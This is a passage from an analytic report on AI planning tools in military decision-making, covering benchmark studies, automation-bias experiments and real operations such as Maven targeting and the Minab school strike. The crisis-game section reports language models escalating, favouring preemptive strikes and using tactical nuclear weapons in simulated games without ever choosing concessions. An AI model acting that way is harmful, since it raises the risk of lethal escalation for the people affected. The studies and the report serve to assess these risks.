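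A tool can combine these methods, for example by using a language model to interpret the commander's intent and a solver to schedule the tankers. Some of the DASH tools may well have worked this way.

### COA-GPT against a human expert

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) compared a language model with reinforcement learning on the same battle. The two researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and used a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

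The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of all the units and short passages of military doctrine. The model gave each friendly unit one order, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. A person could then ask for changes in plain English. To treat the plans alike, the researchers made the same two requests for every one. They first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, then to split most of the ground force and move it toward the enemy's artillery.

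A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. The researchers ran five plans from each version of the software ten times. Even without the two requests, the version that worked from text alone scored higher on average than all the reinforcement learning programs, including one that had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. It wrote its plans in seconds. After the requests, the best version's mean score was 3.4% below that of a human expert who played the battle 15 times.

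That is close, but COA-GPT was at a disadvantage because it gave its orders once, at the start, while the expert directed the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. It also had some advantages. The enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so a plan made in advance was unlikely to go out of date, and the two requests supplied some of a human's tactics. Only one expert took part, so the comparison doesn't show how a typical officer would have done.

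The total score also hides a difference in losses. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than those of the other methods, and the expert's lost the fewest. Ignoring the bridges, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses ten of its own scores 70 points, while one that destroys six and loses none scores 60. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decision-making, warns that rewarding only enemy casualties or captured ground can encourage attrition, and argues that tests should also check whether models respect legal and ethical limits.

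The Army has continued to develop COA-GPT and used it in July 2026 in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can replace parts of the system without rebuilding it. The article describes shortening planning from days or hours to seconds but gives no scores for the plans.

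### More steps and a smarter enemy

Huang and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time to measure how much each part contributed. They also had a single language model write the whole plan in one step.

| Version | Successful missions | Missiles fired | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86% | 9.8 | 1.33 |
| Without the quick assessment of routes | 77% | 12.0 | 1.43 |
| Without the coordinating planner | 73% | 10.8 | 1.97 |
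| One language model, one step | 72% | 12.0 | 2.28 |
| Without the route search | 65% | 12.0 | 2.41 |

The full system did better than the single model by 14 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as a relative improvement of 19.4%. But the version without a route search did worse than the single model, so extra steps do not help if an important one is missing.

These runs used a simple opponent. The researchers also built a stronger one by training a language model to predict where the attacking aircraft would go, so that the defenders could respond. Against this opponent, the full system succeeded 61% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each working alone, succeeded about 49% of the time, and two other models succeeded 13% and 3% of the time.

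The same team built the planner, the simulator and the opponent, which weakens the study. The simulator is two-dimensional, and two of the five planners did better in its "difficult" setting than in its "easy" one. No human planners took part, but human experts ranked seven of the system's finished plans. Their ranking matched the simulation results except that they swapped the top two. A language model that only read the plans gave fourth place to a plan that came sixth in the simulation.

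This is mildly encouraging for DASH, where people apparently judged the plans, because it suggests that experts can tell good plans from bad ones by reading them. However, another table in the paper gives success rates for seven plans numbered the same way, and plan 7, which came last in the ranking, has the highest rate against the stronger opponent. If these are the same plans, the simulation's ranking is a doubtful standard for judging the experts.

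*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) examines only the enemy's choices. It takes some of its terms from the Air Force's Transformational Model, but its test is a small simulation with no language model and no experts. The researchers fixed one friendly plan for each of 50 invented scenarios and generated enemy responses at random. The friendly side won 46 scenarios (92%) when the enemy had only one response, and 41 (82%) when the enemy could pick the best of eight.

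The simulation is too crude to predict how often a real plan would fail. It does show why planners should test a plan against more than one enemy response, since a plan that works against one expected response may fail against another that the enemy could just as easily choose.

### What language models leave out

Before a staff writes a plan, it has to work out what the problem is. This step, called mission analysis, covers the tasks, the limits, the assumptions and the information the commander still needs. *MA-Bench* tests it with ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents that are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. Twenty language models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another language model graded them against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts.

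The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated outright in a single document, 49% for points that required combining several facts and 33% for judgements that the model had to infer. The models were much better at repeating the limits on an operation (72%) than at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%). Letting them reason for longer made no consistent difference.

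About 60% of the failures were omissions. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but a staff officer who needs an airfield would not know which government to ask.

The items are also weighted. A brief earns nine points for covering a critical item, five for an important one and two for a minor one, and it loses five or nine for a harmful mistake. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the points available. Suppose a checklist has one critical item, one important item, one minor item and one critical mistake to avoid. A brief that covers the critical and minor items but makes the mistake scores (9 + 2 − 9)/16, or about 0.13, although it got two of the four items right. The real briefs contained about four harmful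 mistakes each.

The experts often disagreed. Four trained planners graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planners wrote no briefs of their own, because a brief takes a planning team a week or more. The 62% could therefore be better or worse than a human staff would manage, which is the study's main gap.

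Scale AI, the company behind *MA-Bench*, also makes Donovan, an AI system for military users. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. During the game, Donovan, using the model GPT-4o, proposed a plan that looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. A checker like the one in Huang and colleagues' system could have caught the mistake at once if someone had entered the limits.

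### Crisis games

Some of the best-known research on AI and war uses crisis games, in which players act as national leaders and decide whether to threaten, negotiate or attack. This differs from the task of a battle manager planning cover for a frigate, who knows what the commander wants and looks for a way to achieve it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders' decisions in a crisis involve interpreting an adversary's intentions and signaling resolve, and that leaders sometimes need to slow events down. In those situations, speed, the main advantage of the DASH tools, could do harm.

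Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Teams of experts (214 people in one version of the paper, 107 in another) played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models simulated such teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but differed significantly in individual actions. According to *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026), the difference was that the models more strongly preferred aggressive actions such as preemptive strikes. The models' simulated discussions also had what Lamparth's team called a "farcical harmony", without the arguments real teams have.

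In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models controlled countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases with nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose one of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

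GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The study had no human comparison group, and people may use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in reality.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human players, who were students rather than officers or diplomats, in four simulated crises. The models received the same briefings and choices as the students. In the first round, they picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

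Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about that often. This does not show that the models chose badly, because a single group of students seems to have played each country or organization, and a second group might have disagreed with the first just as often.

In an experiment closer to battle planning, Doumanas and colleagues gave language models and military officers of several ranks ten descriptions of real battles, without names, dates or places. The models failed to recognize any of the battles, so they could not simply recall what had happened. The researchers compared both sets of answers with the actual events and concluded that language models could be valuable in support but that fully autonomous AI command was premature. A drawback of this method is that the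 actual events show only what one commander did, and a different plan might have worked better.

### Comparison with the DASH results

The studies support the Air Force's finding that software can write plans very quickly. In 2024, COA-GPT wrote them in seconds using a language model that is now far out of date. The studies also suggest that the work done around the model matters a great deal. In Huang and colleagues' tests, dividing up the task raised the success rate from 72% to 86%, and in DASH 3 the leading company had put a lot of effort into preparing the data.

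The absence of hallucinations in DASH 3 is also consistent with the results of *MA-Bench*, in which fewer than 2% of the missed requirements clearly involved incorrect or unsupported statements. Omissions were far more common, so a team that checks only for invented facts will miss them.

The quality scores are harder to reconcile. In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, while the best model in *MA-Bench* got 62% of the items right and Huang and colleagues' system won 61% of its battles against the stronger opponent. These scores measure different things. A plan may be usable even if it leaves out a third of what an expert would want, and a valid plan may still lose to a clever enemy. The amount of reading probably does not explain the gap, since the smaller packets in *MA-Bench* would fill about 12 pages, fewer than the DASH 3 briefing.

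People also did much better against COA-GPT than in DASH 3, where 48% of the operators' plans were valid. The expert in the Army study played the same battle 15 times and could correct mistakes along the way, while the DASH operators had one hour and unfamiliar problems. This supports the view that the conditions in DASH 3 explain a good part of the gap between people and software. However, DASH 3 tested serving personnel from three countries on several kinds of problem, which makes it the stronger study in that respect.

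The Air Force could adopt several of the other studies' measurements. It has not reported losses, success against an enemy who responds, or how often its evaluators agreed with each other. If the evaluators disagreed as often as the planners in *MA-Bench* did, a different panel might have given noticeably different scores.

The Air Force also has not reported whether the tools gave the same answer when run twice on the same problem. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models for this. Doumanas and colleagues report that the models gave significantly inconsistent answers even under identical conditions. The frigate problem has more than one workable plan, so different answers can all be good, but a battle manager should know if running a tool again might produce an unworkable one. The tools finish in under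 a minute, so the organizers could run each problem 20 times in less than 20 minutes, about as long as an operator took to solve it once.

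## Experiments on how well people check and use machine advice

Ohlund told Henley that the DASH 3 tools could improve speed and accuracy "while still allowing humans to make the final decisions on the battlefield". Having a person make the final decision protects against a bad plan only if that person notices that the plan is bad. Experiments show that people often miss errors in machine advice and also often reject good advice.

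Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. A battle manager who approves a route past an island full of missiles because the software recommended it makes an error of commission. One who does nothing about a late tanker because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

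### West Point cadets and unknown aircraft

Few experiments on automation bias have used military participants. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. About half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young adults with some university education who had done the same task in 2022.

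In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything needed for the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages appear to be out of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

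The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, about the same rate as the public. That figure is probably much too high. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so it would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%, against 4.6% for one still in testing). The young adults hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' result is encouraging for the Air Force because it suggests future officers pay attention to evidence about a tool's reliability. But the cadets compared three features in a picture, which is far easier than finding a gap in a tanker schedule.

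The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to study how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. It found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew a lot were better calibrated. A short introductory course might therefore make a crew more trusting without making it better at spotting errors.

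### Advice that is usually right

People have good reason to be wary of an adviser that is wrong half the time, but the best DASH 3 tool was right 97% of the time. An experiment on matching faces tested advice closer to that accuracy. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both pictures were of the same person. They then saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

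People working alone were right 65.3% of the time. With the system's help they were right 78.9% of the time, but they would have reached 92.3% by accepting every verdict it gave. So people ended up with the wrong answer in at least one in seven of the cases the system got right.

They also adopted some of its mistakes. When the system was wrong about a pair, people's accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by almost a third if they had viewed the faces for ten seconds and by almost half if they had viewed them for two or five. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference between viewing times may be due to chance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, because people gave the advice more weight.

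Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

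An operator who has watched a tool write good plans for two weeks is in much the same position as a radiologist after the first ten mammograms. The operators' growing trust in the tools during DASH 3 is therefore good news only if they also kept catching the bad plans.

Tiredness may make people worse at checking machine advice. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve performance even when participants were alert. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

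### When a reviewer improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising in tasks that people did better than AI and in tasks that involved creating something. Battle planning is a creative task, but in DASH 3 the best tool far outperformed the people, so the pooled results do not clearly favor either using the tool alone or combining it with people.

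A team of two can do better than either member only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell who is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) with a language model and more than 420 people recruited online. On questions about knowledge, long documents and deception, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority of the people were right 49.9% of the time. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored about 78%. Choosing by how confident each side was scored only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

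The same problem arises when a person reviews plans from a tool that is better at writing them. Let *p* be the share of the tool's plans that are valid. A reviewer rejects a share *c* of the bad plans and, by mistake, a share *f* of the good ones, and replaces each rejected plan with another that has a probability *h* of being valid. The share of valid plans after review is

*p*(1 − *f*) + *h*(*pf* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

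In the examples below, the reviewer catches 80% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. These two rates are invented, and so is the assumption that 48% of the reviewer's own plans are valid in every case.

| Valid plans before review | Replacement for a rejected plan | Valid plans after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | The reviewer's own plan | 78% |
| 97% | The reviewer's own plan | 93% |
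| 97% | The tool's next plan, with unrelated errors | 99% |
| 97% | The tool's next plan, with the same errors | 97% |

The reviewer improves the weaker tool's results but worsens the better tool's. Because 97% of the better tool's plans are valid, the reviewer has few bad ones to catch, and most of the rejected plans are good ones that the reviewer replaces with something worse. To improve on 97% with their own plans, reviewers would have to be more than 35 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. Asking the tool for another plan works much better than writing a replacement, unless the new plan has the same fault.

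The calculation may underestimate how well people check plans, because judging a plan is often easier than writing one. An operator who would never have thought of using a destroyer can still notice that a plan has no tanker. But in the face-matching experiment, checking the answer was the same task as finding it. The Air Force could settle this by reporting how many bad plans the DASH operators caught and how many good ones they rejected.

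The percentages also treat all failures alike. If a bad plan would bomb a village, while a mistaken rejection would cost three minutes, a reviewer may be worth having even if the share of valid plans goes down. (The legal and moral reasons for keeping a person in charge do not depend on these percentages at all.)

People and AI can also work separately and combine their answers afterwards. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors. Planners can't average two battle plans like votes, but a crew and a tool could each list the threats along a route and then look into any threat that appears on only one list.

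### The time it takes to check ten plans

In DASH 2, the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, Breaking Defense reported. People took 16 minutes to write three plans. If a battle manager needs five minutes to check each of the software's plans, the review takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as people took to write their own. To finish in 16 minutes, the battle manager would have to check each plan in about 95 seconds.

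The battle manager doesn't have to read all ten plans and can stop at the first good one. If each check takes five minutes, 70% of the plans are valid and their errors are unrelated, finding a valid plan takes 1.4 checks on average, or about seven minutes. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the top three plans is valid. But a crew that wanted only one plan could also have stopped early, since its own plans took an average of five minutes and 20 seconds each. With checks this long, the software would give the crew better or more varied plans but would not save it time.

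Reading only the top few plans also makes the ranking more important. If the tool fails to account for cloud, as one did in DASH 2, the top three plans may all use infrared weapons, and the battle manager will spend 15 minutes rejecting them and have no plan to send. Even when the first plan is valid, a much safer one may be ranked seventh. The commander would then choose among options that the software had already narrowed down.

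Faster checks would probably save the most time. A checking program like the one in Huang and colleagues' system could do the arithmetic, leaving the battle manager to judge whether the plan fits the commander's intent and whether its assumptions still hold. If this cut each check from five minutes to one, reviewing all ten plans would take ten minutes.

### Ways to improve checking

Developers often try to help reviewers by showing how the software reached its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read a long record of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Performance of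 Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its misleading answers.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether recommendations and additional information helped people manage uncrewed vehicles in a simulation. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Additional information improved their decisions further, but only when it came with a recommendation.

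A display can also require reviewers to think before they approve a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, though the difference between them and people given no prompt was not statistically significant. Those who considered failures accepted it most often.

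In a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group did worst. This analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, which contradicts the raw results, so the researchers may have reversed the coding of right and wrong answers. Participants considered the failure questions more helpful, although these gave the worst outcomes in the raw results. The DASH organizers relied heavily on operators' comments to improve the tools, and should probably also count the errors that operators catch with each version.

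Stating an AI's uncertainty has helped people somewhat. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still followed some wrong advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that telling people an AI's error rate reduced the bias they picked up from it. But a confidence score helps only if it is lower for bad plans than for good ones, and this was hardly true of the model that Xu and colleagues tested.

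People with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. It may help more to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion first were more likely to defer to it. A battle manager has no time to write a full plan first, but could take a minute to note the main threats and the commander's limits before opening the software's plan.

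Planting errors in a tool's plans would show whether any of this works for battle managers. If 3% of the plans are bad, a crew has to review about 670 to come across 20 bad ones, but an instructor can put 20 faulty plans into a few days of training and count how many the crew catches. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used this design to test an AI reviewer, planting wrong figures in financial briefs and counting how many lines of the original accounts the reviewer looked up. The Air Force could likewise record which data its operators consult before they approve a plan.

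Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a real operation, however, a plan with planted errors could be dangerous if no one removed it in time.

### Loss of skill

People who no longer write plans may become worse at it. They would then have trouble when jamming cuts off the software. They might also become worse at checking the software's plans, since someone who has not scheduled a tanker in years is less likely to notice that one will arrive late.

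The best-known evidence from real work comes from medicine. After several clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), researchers dispute this result because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and related measures did not fall significantly.

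Controlled experiments mostly cover beginners and short periods. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood code less well, were worse at finding errors in it, and were not significantly more efficient. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants asked for more help when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though some of them may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

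*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a remedy: giving people feedback on how they were using the AI. People who received the feedback handed fewer answers over to the AI, but they did not end up better at working alone than people who had never had AI help.

The risk for battle managers probably depends on the task. The operators may not have had much skill to lose on the unfamiliar problems in DASH 3, and a tool that suggests using a satellite or a destroyer could teach them something. Junior officers who never learn to plan an ordinary airstrike by hand are a greater concern. A two-week trial is too short to detect a gradual loss of skill, but the Air Force could bring the same crews back every six months for a baseline run without the tools.

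## What the use of AI planning tools in real operations shows

The organizers of DASH 3 invented the problems, so the briefing that both sides worked from was correct by definition. In a war, the data can be years out of date, the enemy reacts, and a bad plan can kill people. Reports from real operations therefore cover things that a two-week trial leaves out.

Real operations are weaker evidence in other ways. Nobody fights the same battle both with and without the software. Commanders keep their records secret, no independent evaluators score the plans, and most of the public information comes from people who built, bought or used the tools. These limits all apply to Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

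### Threat warnings in two or three seconds

Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee on May 12 that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports how it worked. MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were in danger from the first day of the war. The military had Top Secret intelligence that could help them, but someone had to convert it to the lower Secret level before crews could receive it. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. With AI "bots", nine crew members could do this in two or three seconds.

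At 180 knots, a drone covers 60 to 90 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes. It could fly well within range of a missile battery before its crew learned the battery was there.

The time saved is easy to believe, but the number of aircraft saved is much harder to establish. Conley said the command had data, but Seck's article gives none, and any figure would depend on a guess about what would have happened without the warnings. If crews turned away from a missile battery 100 times after a warning, and the batteries would otherwise have hit one aircraft in 20, the tool saved five. If half the crews would have noticed the danger anyway, it saved only two or three. American strikes on Iran's air defenses also protected aircraft. The claim still deserves some weight, because Conley made it to a committee that can ask for the data.

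Conley described the people as "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Nobody can check a message properly in two or three seconds, so the software was probably passing on warnings by itself under general supervision. That is more independence than Ohlund means by "on the loop", where a person makes the final choice. However, the tool only delivered information. The crews still decided where to fly, and Conley does not describe software writing a plan.

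### Applications for Transportation Command

US Transportation Command moves troops, cargo and medical patients for the whole military. When the war began, its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from another building onto the floor of the operations center. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, says the group built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. He wanted a basic working version of each within 24 hours, which the developers then improved using the staff's comments. The DASH trials used much the same method, but Transportation Command was working with real aircraft and cargo.

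One application read the State Department cables that reached the command's political adviser and summarized those likely to affect the command's work, such as cables about base access or overflight restrictions. The team later used the tool on data about aircraft and cargo movements. Each morning the commander, Gen. Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing this summary.

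Samuelson, who supervised the work, is the only source for these figures, but the time saving is plausible because the data were already in one system. Some of the prototypes were still in use in November, which suggests the staff found them helpful. Samuelson gave no error rate.

Some errors would be easier to find than others. Anyone can check the number of late flights against the flight records. But if a country closes its airspace from midnight and the summary leaves out the cable announcing this, a planner who reads only the summary has no reason to look for the cable and may send a transport aircraft on a route it can't use.

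The cable summaries gave planners information about limits on their plans, and the morning report showed the commander how the previous day's plans had gone, so neither application did what the DASH 3 tools did.

### Finding targets and planning strikes with Maven

The Transportation Command applications ran on the Maven Smart System, which was built by the software company Palantir and is now central to American targeting. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with AI. In February 2024, an official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said the project's software had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had said this publicly about individual strikes.

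Finding a target and planning an attack on it are different tasks, and only the second resembles DASH 3. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes both. In the earlier launcher example, an image-recognition program would put a yellow box around the truck in the drone's video. The battle manager could then select the truck, see which aircraft and weapons were nearby, and compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The manager could also order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

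Maven also helps write the plan. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference on March 12 that it generates courses of action for strike units. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that these include the direction of attack and the munitions. The accounts do not make clear whether the courses of action also cover everything the DASH 3 tools were supposed to consider, such as tankers, jamming and where each aircraft ends up.

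| Task | What Maven does | Closest 2025 trial | Public accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and label objects | Marks them in images and video | No direct equivalent | About 60% in 2024 |
| Choose forces or weapons | Ranks the options for a strike | DASH 2 | None known |
| Build a course of action | Proposes how to carry out the attack | DASH 3 | None known |

The 60% figure for Maven comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. People recognized objects more accurately than the software, the opposite of the DASH 3 result for planning. The figure is old, though, and CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since an assessment of military exercises in 2023 and 2024.

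In those exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a well-known targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the original cell. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. But the comparison is between an exercise and a real war, and some of the difference may come from twenty years of improvements in networks and sensors.

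The public figures for Operation Epic Fury are mostly counts of targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven but doesn't explain the earlier figure. Planners don't necessarily make each decision in 86 seconds, because they can prepare many strikes before a war starts. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

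According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". If this is right, software did some of the planning during the campaign. The account does not show how good the plans were, how many of them people rejected, or how much people changed them before approving them. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

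The system has also changed since then. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove the model from their military products. A different language model may make different mistakes, so a good record from March would not be enough to judge a later version.

A high rate of strikes did not end the war. By July, Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. His criticism applies more to the strategy than to the software, since a well-planned strike can still serve a strategy that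 fails. But planning a strike in one minute instead of 19 is much less useful once few useful targets remain.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighboring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor put the toll at 156. The school had once been part of a military base. The US has not formally accepted responsibility, but Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

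Most of the evidence about the cause of the strike points to old data. Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the site had become a school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators also found that people had missed an analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not exchange information properly. The analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike.

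Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised, but also that it is unclear whether AI played a role. In November, O'Connor cited press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred reporters' questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

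The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a role for AI. Software could have identified the building in satellite images or copied an old database entry into a new target list. It could also have played no part in choosing the building, while the pace of the campaign left people less time to check it. The public evidence does not establish which of these happened, if any did.

The Pentagon's investigation might settle this, but its findings remain secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that a US official had told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported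 that the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on November 3, and O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released the report.

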